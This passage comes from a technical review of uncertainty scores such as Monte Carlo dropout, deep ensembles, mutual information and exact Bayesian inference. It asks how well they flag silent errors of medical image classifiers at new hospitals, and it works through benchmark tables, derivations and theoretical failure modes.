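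Their comparison is unusually fair to MSR because they trained every network with dropout and varied only whether it stayed on at test time. They point out that other studies, including *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), took the MSR baseline from a network trained without dropout. There, an advantage for dropout could come from the training rather than the repeated predictions.

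The main limitation is that most of the six datasets contain no shift, so the finding applies mainly to errors on familiar data. PathMNIST is an exception, since its training and test images come from different clinical centres. The ensembles also have only three members, fewer than the usual five.

### Dropout at unseen hospitals

Jaeger and colleagues tested dropout on images from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Using Camelyon17, the lymph-node tissue images, they trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate.

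The table shows the results at the unseen hospitals. In the units used here, an AURC of 143 means that the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverage levels, was 14.3%.

| Network | Score | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MSR | 143 | 73.9% | 0.712 |
| Convolutional | Dropout, MSR of the average | 151 | 73.6% | 0.700 |
| Convolutional | Dropout, mutual information | 164 | 73.6% | 0.668 |
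| Transformer | MSR | 62.5 | 83.4% | 0.786 |
| Transformer | Dropout, MSR of the average | 304 | 60.5% | 0.644 |
| Transformer | Dropout, mutual information | 316 | 60.5% | 0.636 |

With dropout, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and its ranking became slightly worse. The gap between 143 and 151 may be noise, because results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them. The two dropout scores use the same predictions, so the rise from 151 to 164 comes entirely from worse ranking by mutual information.

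The transformer's AURC rose almost fivefold with dropout, mostly because the network made more than twice as many errors. At 60.5% accuracy, even confidence scores that ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one would have given an AURC of about 91, worse than the 62.5 of plain MSR. The ranking also got worse, with failure AUROC falling from 0.786 to 0.644.

This result is weaker evidence about repeated predictions than it seems, because the two rows describe different networks. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned the dropout transformer separately, with dropout on and a learning rate three times as high. They chose each learning rate by its AURC on validation images. On new images from the familiar hospitals, the dropout transformer had the better AURC, 0.05 compared with 0.09, so a developer who chose between the two networks on familiar data would have picked the one that failed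 at the new hospitals.

The reversal did not occur on every dataset. With the transformer, dropout roughly doubled the AURC on unseen subgroups of wildlife photographs, from 70.6 to 145, but barely changed it on BREEDS, a set of everyday photographs (105 and 108).

Rounding very high probabilities may also have made MSR look worse than it is in some earlier studies. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's MSR had a failure AUROC of 0.859 at the standard 32 bits and 0.949 at the 64 bits that Jaeger and colleagues used for all their comparisons.

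### Whether the choice of metric decides the result

Jaeger and colleagues defend AURC with one of their own comparisons, between ConfidNet and dropout on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, a second network that learns to estimate whether the classifier is right, ranked errors better than dropout, with a failure AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.875. However, the dropout classifier was more accurate (75.5% compared with 73.3%) and had the better AURC (67.0 compared with 72.7). ConfidNet would rank higher on failure AUROC alone, although it leaves more silent errors on average.

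AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues prefer because it gives less weight to the most confident errors, depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the failure AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

The first term comes from correct predictions ranked below errors. The second remains even with a perfect ranking, because at high coverage the system has to accept some errors.

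Applying the formula to the average accuracies and failure AUROCs in the table gives approximately 90, 93 and 99 (again times 1,000) for the three convolutional rows and 43, 163 and 165 for the transformer rows. The order is the same as under AURC, so the dispute does not affect the conclusion about unseen hospitals.

The formula also separates the effect of the transformer's lower accuracy from that of its worse ranking. If only its accuracy had fallen, from 83.4% to 60.5%, the AUGRC would have risen from 43 to about 129 instead of 163. The drop in accuracy therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise, and the worse ranking accounts for the rest.

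The choice of metric matters more when dropout improves accuracy but not ranking. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 72.8% to 75.0% and improved its AURC from 93.0 to 81.4. Dropout prevented some errors in this test, but the remaining errors were no easier to detect, with a failure AUROC of 0.865 without dropout and 0.866 with it.

### Small gains on medical images from new sources

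Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended this kind of test to four medical tasks. They created shifts by holding back images from one source, such as a hospital or a public X-ray collection, or images of some types of disease. They trained all networks with dropout, which removes one of the differences that complicate the transformer result.

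The table gives the AURC in percent, averaged over three training runs. Lower values are better.

| Images | Test condition | MSR | Dropout, MSR of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Same sources | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Corrupted images | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Chest X-rays | New source | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions | Same sources | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Skin lesions | Corrupted images | 0.913 | 0.913 |
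| Skin lesions | New site | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Skin lesions | Unseen lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | Same batches | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Cell microscopy | Corrupted images | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Cell microscopy | New batches | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Lung nodules on CT | Same types | 6.69 | 5.80 |
| Lung nodules on CT | Corrupted images | 8.18 | 7.13 |
| Lung nodules on CT | Unseen types | 12.1 | 11.5 |

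Outside the skin images, dropout did better in eight of nine conditions, and Bungert and colleagues rate it the best method overall. But its advantage was small on X-rays from a new source, where it matters most. The change of source had raised the AURC by about half, and dropout reduced it by about 4%.

On the skin data, the results for all three dropout scores in the study match those for MSR to every printed digit in all four conditions. Real differences between repeated predictions would probably change the order of at least a few images. Dropout may therefore have had little or no effect in this network, perhaps because it was not active at test time. If so, the tie at 49.3 is no evidence about dropout. It still shows that MSR failed on unseen lesion types, since on average about half of the accepted predictions were wrong.

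The averages also combine opposite effects. On chest X-rays, dropout worsened the AURC when the images were darker and improved it when they were brighter. A score by DeVries and Taylor performed best at one new skin clinic but did worse than other methods at another. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method will work on its images just because it worked at another site.

Because no score reliably prevented silent errors, Bungert and colleagues built a tool to examine the errors themselves. It maps the network's internal representation of each image to a point in three dimensions, so that images with similar representations lie close together. Selecting a point displays its image.

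When the images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York were held out of training, some of its malignant lesions lay deep inside the cluster of benign ones. The classifier had learned from malignant lesions at the other clinics, and these were smaller, brighter and rounder, so it called them benign. Their confidence scores (here from ConfidNet) were high enough for the predictions to be accepted.

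Among the unseen lesion types, benign lesions with rough skin and irregular shapes resembled the malignant lesions in the training data, and the most confident errors appeared to follow this pattern. Artificial brightening could make a malignant lesion look smoother and more benign.

However, most silent errors lay near the border between the clusters, where a good confidence score should have been low, so a better score might catch some of them. A score computed from the same representation is much less likely to catch a malignant lesion deep inside the benign cluster. These observations rest on selected examples, and a three-dimensional map can distort distances, so they do not show how common each kind of error is.

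### Evidence on ensembles under real shift

Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Bungert and colleagues tested deep ensembles, so their results support the claim that dropout adds little, but not the same claim about ensembles.

Band and colleagues provide a suitable test for retinal photographs. They train classifiers on 35,126 photographs from the United States and test them on 2,929 from India, with different patients and equipment. In a second test, they train only on images with at most moderate retinopathy and test on severe cases. They rank images by total uncertainty, because both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to a wrong prediction, and measure performance on the images that are not referred at every referral rate. This measures what a hospital needs to know, provided that all methods start from comparably trained networks.

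In the classification results from the previous section, ensemble uncertainty stayed informative on pathology slides from a new cohort but not on thyroid ultrasound images from a new source.

The clearest evidence in favour of ensembles comes from segmentation, where a network outlines an organ instead of choosing a label. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative benchmarking of failure detection methods in medical image segmentation*, tested several failure detection methods on five public collections of 3D images under realistic shifts. The best simple method was the pairwise Dice score, which measures the average overlap between every two outlines drawn by different ensemble members. Low overlap suggests that the segmentation has failed.

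Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, then tested this idea on an ensemble of five networks that a cancer centre was already using to outline the liver. Three readers judged its outlines on 400 internal scans and on 100 external scans from 69 sites in seven countries. An outline counted as a failure if it needed major editing. The ensemble failed on 13 internal scans and 5 external ones.

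The researchers set each method's threshold on 400 other scans and kept it fixed. The table shows how many scans each method would send to a human, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity. The last row is Bennett and colleagues' proposed variant, which compares the surfaces of the outlines and counts points within 2 mm as matching.

| Score | Internal scans referred | Internal failures caught | External scans referred | External failures caught |
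|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 21% | 7 of 13 | 48% | 2 of 5 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 38% | 10 of 13 | 49% | 5 of 5 |
| Pairwise Dice | 25% | 11 of 13 | 28% | 5 of 5 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 15% | 13 of 13 | 27% | 5 of 5 |

On the external scans, MSR and ensemble uncertainty created nearly the same workload. MSR caught two of the five failures, about as many as random referral would, while ensemble uncertainty caught all five. All the scores were applied to the same outlines, so differences in outline accuracy can't explain the result.

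However, the counts are small, so even a method that catches five failures out of five could have a true detection rate as low as about 48% at the 95% confidence level. Bennett and colleagues also found that the methods based on several networks did significantly better as a group than those based on one output, which is stronger evidence than any single row.

Ensembles may do better in segmentation because outlines can differ in more ways than labels can. Five networks can draw a liver's border in five different places, while five classifiers of a skin lesion can differ only in the probabilities they assign to "benign" and "malignant". MSR is also at a disadvantage in segmentation because software has to condense its values for a very large number of image points into one score per scan. The advantage of ensembles in segmentation therefore may not carry over to classifiers that give one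 label per image.

For those classifiers, ensembles usually make fewer errors, but researchers have not shown that they consistently detect the remaining errors better than MSR does. Fewer studies have tested ensembles than dropout at new hospitals, so ensemble performance there is less certain.

### Why extra predictions add little

Because predictive entropy and MSR rank two-class cases identically, extra predictions can improve either score only by changing the averaged probability. Dropout samples, which stay close to one set of trained weights, often change it very little. (The equivalence assumes that the classifier predicts the more probable class. A screening program may call an image diseased at a probability of only 0.3, and its confidence in the predicted class then no longer follows the entropy.)

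Ensemble members can differ more than Monte Carlo dropout samples do, but they often make the same mistakes. The five methods that Koole and colleagues compared on skin lesions also often made the same mistakes as each other.

Mutual information uses the extra predictions in another way. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that shows what it responds to. For two classes it becomes

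$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $p$ is the disease probability in each prediction, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is its variance and $\mu$ is its average.

Suppose two passes give image A disease probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and give image B 0.91 and 0.99. The averages are 0.50 for A and 0.95 for B. If these averages are calibrated, the prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong for A and a 5% chance for B. But the mutual information is about 0.005 nats for A and 0.019 for B, so a system that ranks by mutual information would refer B first, whereas one that ranks by MSR or entropy would refer A first.

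Many ordinary errors are ambiguous cases like the first image, which probably explains part of mutual information's poor showing on Camelyon17.

Jaeger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mutual information on unfamiliar kinds of cases, where it should have one because epistemic uncertainty is high. When they tested a convolutional network on photographs of animal species missing from its training data, mutual information had a failure AUROC of 0.769, while the average entropy of the separate predictions, supposedly a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, reached 0.868. Mutual information did slightly better in some other tests with unseen classes. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of uncertainty could not be told apart by their practical benefits.

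### Where mutual information does better

Toure and Stephens report two results in favour of mutual information, the first of which concerns missed diabetic retinopathy. They trained a Bayesian network to sort retinal photographs into four grades, the two most severe of which require treatment, and made 30 predictions per image. The photographs came from three pooled datasets, so the network was not tested on a new source.

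The miss rate among accepted images is the share of patients needing treatment whom the classifier assigned to one of the two milder grades. When the system referred 20% of images, this rate was 34% with mutual information, 40% with predictive entropy and 44% with MSR. It was 30% with a score designed to respond only to disagreement about the two severe grades.

Averaged over all coverages, the miss rate with MSR was 64%, well above its 44% at a coverage of 80%, so it must have risen as the system referred more images. MSR referred the severe cases that the classifier had recognized at a higher rate than those it had missed, leaving confident misses as a larger share of the remaining severe cases. MSR was clearly the worse choice for this kind of silent error.

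The result shows that a hospital mainly worried about missed disease should directly test how well a score catches it. It does not show that mutual information catches more errors in total, because the measure ignores false alarms and confusion between the two severe grades. Which score works best also depends on how the predictions are produced. When Toure and Stephens switched to Monte Carlo dropout, the score for disagreement about severe grades lost nearly all its advantage over mutual information.

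The second result comes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Toure and Stephens trained a network to predict death in intensive care patients, using 44 measurements per patient, then gave it the records of newborns, a group absent from the training data. They tested how well the uncertainty scores separated newborns from patients like those in the training data. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.688 for MSR. With a deep ensemble, mutual information reached 0.752.

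This advantage is in detecting newborns, not in catching errors. Flagging a newborn counts as a success even when the network correctly predicts that the baby will survive, so that the referral prevents no error. Accepting a wrong prediction that an ordinary patient will survive also counts as a success, because the patient is not a newborn.

Detecting unfamiliar cases is the same as detecting errors only when every unfamiliar case leads to an error, as happens when a patient's disease is not among the classifier's classes. At a new hospital, many predictions are still correct even though all the images are unfamiliar. For example, the thyroid ensemble's members disagreed more on the new dataset, but their disagreement did not identify which predictions were wrong.

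Jaeger and colleagues compared the two tasks with the same transformer, using a score designed for unfamiliar images. The score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers, it was better than MSR at rejecting pictures of animals and other objects (AURC 48.8 versus 52.7). On tissue from unseen hospitals, it was worse (95.1 versus 62.5). Accuracy was 83.4% with both scores, so the difference came only from how they ranked the images.

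## Shifts that leave the posterior variance unchanged

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, but referral based on even a perfect estimate would miss some errors. Epistemic uncertainty depends on how well the training data determine a prediction. If the data determine it well and the relation between images and diagnoses then changes, the prediction becomes wrong while the uncertainty stays low. This is easy to check in Bayesian linear regression, where the uncertainty has an exact formula.

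### The variance formula contains no labels

Linear regression predicts a number $y$, such as a severity score, from a list of features $x$. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The Bayesian version starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and uses the training cases to turn it into a posterior. Suppose each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of $\tau^2$, and the labels contain random noise with a known variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is

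$$\ln p(w \mid \text{data}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\, w^\top w + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying out the squares and sorting the terms by powers of $w$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{2}\, w^\top \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\right) w + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, w^\top \sum_i x_i y_i + \text{constant}$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian distribution. The matrix in brackets alone determines the spread of the Gaussian, and the labels $y_i$ appear only in the second term, which shifts its centre. The posterior covariance $S$ is the inverse of the bracket, and the predictive variance for a new input $x_*$ is

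$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = x_*^\top S\, x_* + \sigma^2, \qquad S = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

The first part is the epistemic variance and the second is the noise. Both depend only on the training inputs, the new input and the two variances fixed in advance.

The same property holds for a much larger family of models. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use the corresponding formula for Gaussian processes. These are models defined by a kernel $k$, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs for two inputs should vary together:

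$$\mathrm{Var}(f_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top \left(K + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $f_*$ is the output without noise, $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ contains those between the training inputs and the new one. The formula again contains no labels. Linear regression is the special case $k(x, x') = \tau^2 x^\top x'$. The formula also covers Bayesian neural networks for regression in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where they become Gaussian processes.

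The training labels do affect the variance if developers estimate the noise or the kernel settings from the data. They also affect it in classifiers, whose posterior is not exactly Gaussian. But the variance, like any score computed from the training data and the new image, is the same whatever the patient's true diagnosis is.

### An example with two features

Set the prior variance and the noise variance to 1. There are 100 training cases with two features, each valued +1 or −1, and 25 cases for each of the four combinations. The features are then uncorrelated, the bracket is 101 times the identity matrix, and the epistemic variance at the point (1, 1) is

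$$\frac{1}{101} + \frac{1}{101} = 0.0198$$

Suppose the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the noise in the training labels averages out. The model then predicts 1.98 at (1, 1), close to the true mean of 2.

Now a new device flips the sign of the first feature, recording +1 where the old device recorded −1. A case that appears as (1, 1) would have been (−1, 1) on the old device, so its true mean is −1. The model still predicts 1.98, with the same epistemic variance of 0.0198. Its predictive standard deviation, including noise, is 1.01, which implies an error of about 3 or more in roughly 3 of 1,000 cases. On the new device, an error of about 3 is typical at (1, 1).

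More training data from the old device would make the model more certain of the wrong answer. With 10,000 cases, the epistemic variance would be 0.0002. Gillis and Trappenberg note that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the amount of data goes to infinity, but this guarantee applies to data from the same source.

Even labelled cases from the new device would not raise the variance. If the hospital adds 100 of them, again 25 per combination, the first feature has opposite effects in the two devices' data, so its estimated weight drops to 0. The model then predicts 0.50 at (1, 1), which is wrong for both devices, while the epistemic variance halves to 0.00995. If the model estimated the noise from the data, this conflict would raise its noise estimate from 1 to about 3.25, but the increase would count as aleatoric uncertainty, equally large for every case.

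The variance does respond to a different change. Suppose the second feature was always 0 in training. The data then contain no information about its weight, which keeps its prior variance of 1, and the epistemic variance at (1, 1) is

$$\frac{1}{101} + 1 = 1.01$$

This is about 100 times the variance of the training cases, so any reasonable threshold flags the case. The flag means only that the input is unfamiliar. If the true weight of the second feature is 0, the prediction is fine and the referral is unnecessary.

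The example assumes that the two features are uncorrelated and that the model uses both to compute its uncertainty. When two features nearly always agree in the training data, the problems described in the section on shortcut features arise. A network that discards a feature before computing its uncertainty has feature collapse.

### Changes of meaning in practice

A new definition of the disease is the simplest case. If a new guideline moves the boundary between mild and referable retinopathy, a photograph that counted as negative last year can count as positive this year. The model's posterior variance for that photograph stays the same because the photograph hasn't changed.

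A change in prevalence also leaves the posterior variance of each image unchanged, as in the earlier breast-mass example. It changes how often each kind of image occurs, which a hospital could notice over many cases but not from the score of a single image.

A disease can also look normal on another device. A low-resolution camera may blur out the tiny haemorrhages of early retinopathy, so a diseased eye produces the same image as a healthy one. That image lies among thousands of healthy training images, where the variance is lowest.

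The last case is a shift in an unmeasured cause. Suppose a model predicts complications from a scan without knowing whether the patient takes a certain drug. For patients with a given scan, the risk is 5% with the drug and 45% without it. If 90% of these patients take the drug at the training hospital, the model learns their average risk, 9%. At a hospital where only 10% take it, the average risk is 41%, but the model still outputs 9%. During training, the effect of the missing information looked like noise. This illustrates Gillis and Trappenberg's point that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the features a model receives.

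Most real shifts change both how the images look and what they mean. This could explain why the thyroid ensemble's disagreement rose on the new dataset without identifying the errors. The different cropping and equipment may have raised disagreement by making all the images unfamiliar, while the lower share of malignant nodules may have caused many of the errors.

### How a large score hides variance

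Classifiers can be overconfident even when the variance does rise. A two-class network first computes a raw score $a$, called the logit, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function $\mathrm{s}(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. A Bayesian network has a whole distribution of logits for each image and averages the resulting probabilities. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation for this average. For logits with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, it is

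$$p \approx \mathrm{s}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The variance moves the probability towards 0.5 only by scaling down the mean logit, so it has little effect when the mean is large. The table applies the formula to three images with the same logit variance.

| Mean logit | Confidence without variance | Confidence with a variance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 77.7% |
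| 8 | 99.97% | 99.3% |

For the third image, the predicted chance of an error rises about twentyfold, from 0.03% to 0.7%, but the prediction would still be accepted at nearly every threshold. The variance would have to reach about 16 to lower confidence to 95%, and about 31 to lower it to 90%. The approximation also understates confidence here, giving 99.3% where calculating the average numerically gives about 99.8%.

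Switching to mutual information does not help. With a logit variance of 4, mutual information is about 0.23 nats when the mean logit is 0 and about 0.004 nats when the mean is 8. The sampled networks' logits vary equally in both cases, but at a mean of 8 almost all of the networks give probabilities close to 1.

A score computed directly from the logits avoids this compression. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, propose a family of Bayesian scores based on average logits. They compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones, using networks trained on at most 5,000 images of digits or everyday objects. The Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding deterministic ones. This is encouraging for medicine, where training sets are often small. However, detecting unfamiliar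 inputs is not the same as detecting errors, and no score based on logits can detect a change in what a familiar input means.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ordinary classifiers built from ReLU networks, a very common type, become confident about images that look nothing like their training data. The hidden units of a ReLU network use the function $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

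Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region it is a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a growing number $\alpha$ traces a path through these regions. Because the regions are convex, the path cannot return to one it has left, so it eventually stays in a single region. There, the logits change linearly with $\alpha$, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear function in a region, and the result holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues point out that neither rescaling the logits nor adding an option to reject uncertain cases solves the problem.

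The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel brightness has a limited range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect with random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, multiplying a noise image by about 8 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence. The scaling pushed brightness values outside the valid range, but after the researchers forced them back into it, 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

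Their remedy was to train the network to give low confidence on noise images, including the most misleading variants nearby. It worked well on pictures very different from the training images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, it stayed at 76%. A new hospital's images resemble the training images at least as closely as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, so training on noise would probably help little there. A later proposal, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that becomes the most probable far from the training data, which provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence there. This method too concerns inputs far from the training data.

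Averaging over weights also limits the problem. Kristiadi and colleagues show that for a two-class ReLU network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights, confidence far from the data has an upper bound below 1. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough. As the input grows, the mean logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio approaches a fixed value.

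The bound can still be high. If the image with mean logit 8 and variance 4 moves outwards so that the mean and standard deviation grow in proportion, the approximation gives a limiting confidence of 99.8%, up from 99.3% at the start. In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig trace the remaining overconfidence to the logit's variance, which grows only with the square of the distance. Adding infinitely many features makes the variance grow with the cube, and confidence then falls to its minimum far away.

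In the first paper's experiments, an ordinary network trained on two classes of handwritten digits was 100% confident on strongly scaled noise, and the last-layer method reduced this to 67.5%. With all ten digits, the last-layer method left confidence at 99.9%, while a Gaussian over all layers reduced it to 55.6%. The gains were small on more realistic inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 for separating test images from house numbers.

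Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the theory to dropout and ensembles. Their motivating example is a hospital model that predicts complications and becomes less reliable when the patients or protocols change, which staff may notice only after further harm. They let a single feature grow without limit while the others stay fixed, as when a laboratory value has a gross entry error. They prove that MSR, the variance of the class probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values, so beyond some point, moving further from the training data no longer raises the uncertainty.

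These fixed values can be high or low. If three of five ensemble members approach probability 1 for "benign" and the other two approach probability 1 for "malignant", mutual information approaches 0.67 nats. If all five approach probability 1 for the same class, it approaches 0, as for lesion A in the earlier example. The theorem covers any finite set of ReLU networks that meets its conditions, so drawing the networks from the exact posterior would not avoid the problem.

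The main condition is that the growing feature affects every logit in the final region. This can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. In a two-dimensional test with one network, Ulmer and Cinà found that the condition failed at about 6% of the points they plotted. They also found that an ensemble trained to keep its members different had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble. They left open whether the theorem extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many newer networks use.

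### Failures caused by approximation

Some failures come from the approximations that make Bayesian neural networks computationally feasible. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) study two of them in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*: Monte Carlo dropout and the factorised Gaussian, which treats all weights as independent.

Suppose a model is trained on patients aged 20 to 30 and 70 to 80, then given a patient aged 50. The variance of its output should be higher for this patient than for those it was trained on. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with one hidden layer cannot produce this increase if dropout leaves the inputs intact. The variance is then a convex function of the input, so between two points it can never exceed the larger of the values at the two ends. If it is low for both age groups, it is low for everyone between them.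 A similar limit holds for factorised Gaussians along certain lines, where the variance between two points cannot exceed the sum of the values at the two ends.

The reason is visible in the formula for one hidden layer. Once the first layer's weights are fixed, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max\bigl(0, a_i(x)\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is a constant offset. Each squared term is convex, and a sum of convex functions with positive factors is convex too. Correlations between the weights would add terms that can be negative, which would allow a peak in the middle, but both approximations rule them out.

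To find out whether exact inference has the same limit, Foong and colleagues used two references. One was the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network. The other was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. On a small dataset with two separate clusters, both gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the clusters themselves, while dropout and the factorised Gaussian were equally confident in both places. The fault therefore lies in the approximation. (Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, but there the shape follows from the assumption that the true relation is linear.)

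Deeper networks do not have this mathematical limitation. With two hidden layers, both approximations can represent almost any pattern of means and variances, provided that dropout is not applied to the inputs. But training does not necessarily find a good pattern, and in experiments with deeper networks the same lack of uncertainty often remained. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise report that approximations that require little computation often differ substantially from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results.

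A second failure appears as networks get larger. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in a larger network, because the same data has to determine more weights, and it should also be higher when there is less data. In the experiments in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that it instead collapsed in large models and sometimes also with little training data. They warn that this collapse undermines the use of Bayesian neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, which depends on epistemic uncertainty.

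*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers an explanation and extends the finding to convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its hypothesis is that a wide network already behaves like the average of many smaller predictors. If each network averages 100 independent predictors, for example, the variance between networks is a hundredth of the variance between the predictors, and the standard deviation is a tenth. The networks in an ensemble would therefore agree on nearly everything, including their mistakes. The paper also describes an attempt to recover the lost disagreement by extracting the smaller predictors from a trained network.

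Size alone probably does not explain the collapse. In a small test by Foong and colleagues, exact inference in an infinitely wide network still gave clear uncertainty between the clusters. This suggests that the cause is how researchers train large networks and approximate inference in them, although one regression problem cannot settle the question. Results on small training sets also partly conflict, since Raina and Schmah found Bayesian scores useful there. Whatever the cause, a hospital that replaces its classifier with a larger one should not keep the old threshold on mutual information, because the new model might refer far fewer cases without being more accurate.

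### Failures that exact inference would share

Exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, so better approximations to it can't solve every problem. D'Angelo and Henning show this with a model that allows only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which give different predictions for every input. Once the data have ruled out $h$, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs far outside the range of the training data. The posterior depends on the model's initial assumptions, and Bayes' rule does not require them to allow for uncertainty about new kinds of input.

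The kernel encodes a Gaussian process's assumptions. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the correlation between two outputs depends only on the distance between their inputs and decreases as that distance grows. The prior variance is the same everywhere, and the posterior variance is lower only near training inputs, so it stays high at unfamiliar inputs. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, by contrast, does not behave like a measure of distance, and its prior variance differs from input to input.

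D'Angelo and Henning tested the ReLU kernel with exact inference on pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair and coding the two labels as −1 and 1. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing, although the model had never seen clothing. These two extremes do not show how often clothing gets a lower variance than a digit, but because inference was exact, poor approximation cannot be the cause. On small two-dimensional problems, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with networks of ordinary width produced similar patterns of uncertainty.

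The RBF kernel helps with inputs that are far from the training data, but it would not detect the reversed feature in the two-feature example. The new case at (1, 1) has the same inputs as 25 training cases, so with a prior variance and noise variance of 1, its epistemic variance is at most 1/26, or about 0.038.

Making good predictions on new inputs also conflicts with flagging them. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating wave with two Gaussian processes, one with an RBF kernel and one with a kernel that assumes a repeating pattern. The second had about half the mean squared error on held-out data (0.014 compared with 0.029), but its variance remained low far outside the range of the training data. That low variance is correct if the wave continues there. Similarly, a developer may build a classifier on the assumption that a lesion means the same thing on every scanner. If the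 assumption holds, the classifier is more accurate and suitably confident on a new scanner, but if it fails, the classifier makes errors without raising its uncertainty.

Accurate Bayesian inference can also make predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared Bayesian networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ordinary networks, which are trained to find one best set of weights. The Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on strongly pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On corrupted handwritten digits, the Bayesian networks also did worse than ensembles of ten ordinary networks under most types of corruption.

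The second half of the two-feature example explains this. The corner pixels of the digit images are always black (value 0) in training, so the training data contain no information about their weights. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior for such a weight equals its prior. Ordinary training sets the weight to its most probable value under the prior, normally 0, so the network ignores the pixel. The Bayesian network instead draws the weight at random from the prior. When noise or fog brightens the corners, these random weights multiply nonzero values and disturb the prediction. The same happens with any fixed linear relation between the inputs, such as two pixels that always have the same brightness in training. Medical images contain similar regions, such as the black border around a retinal photograph.

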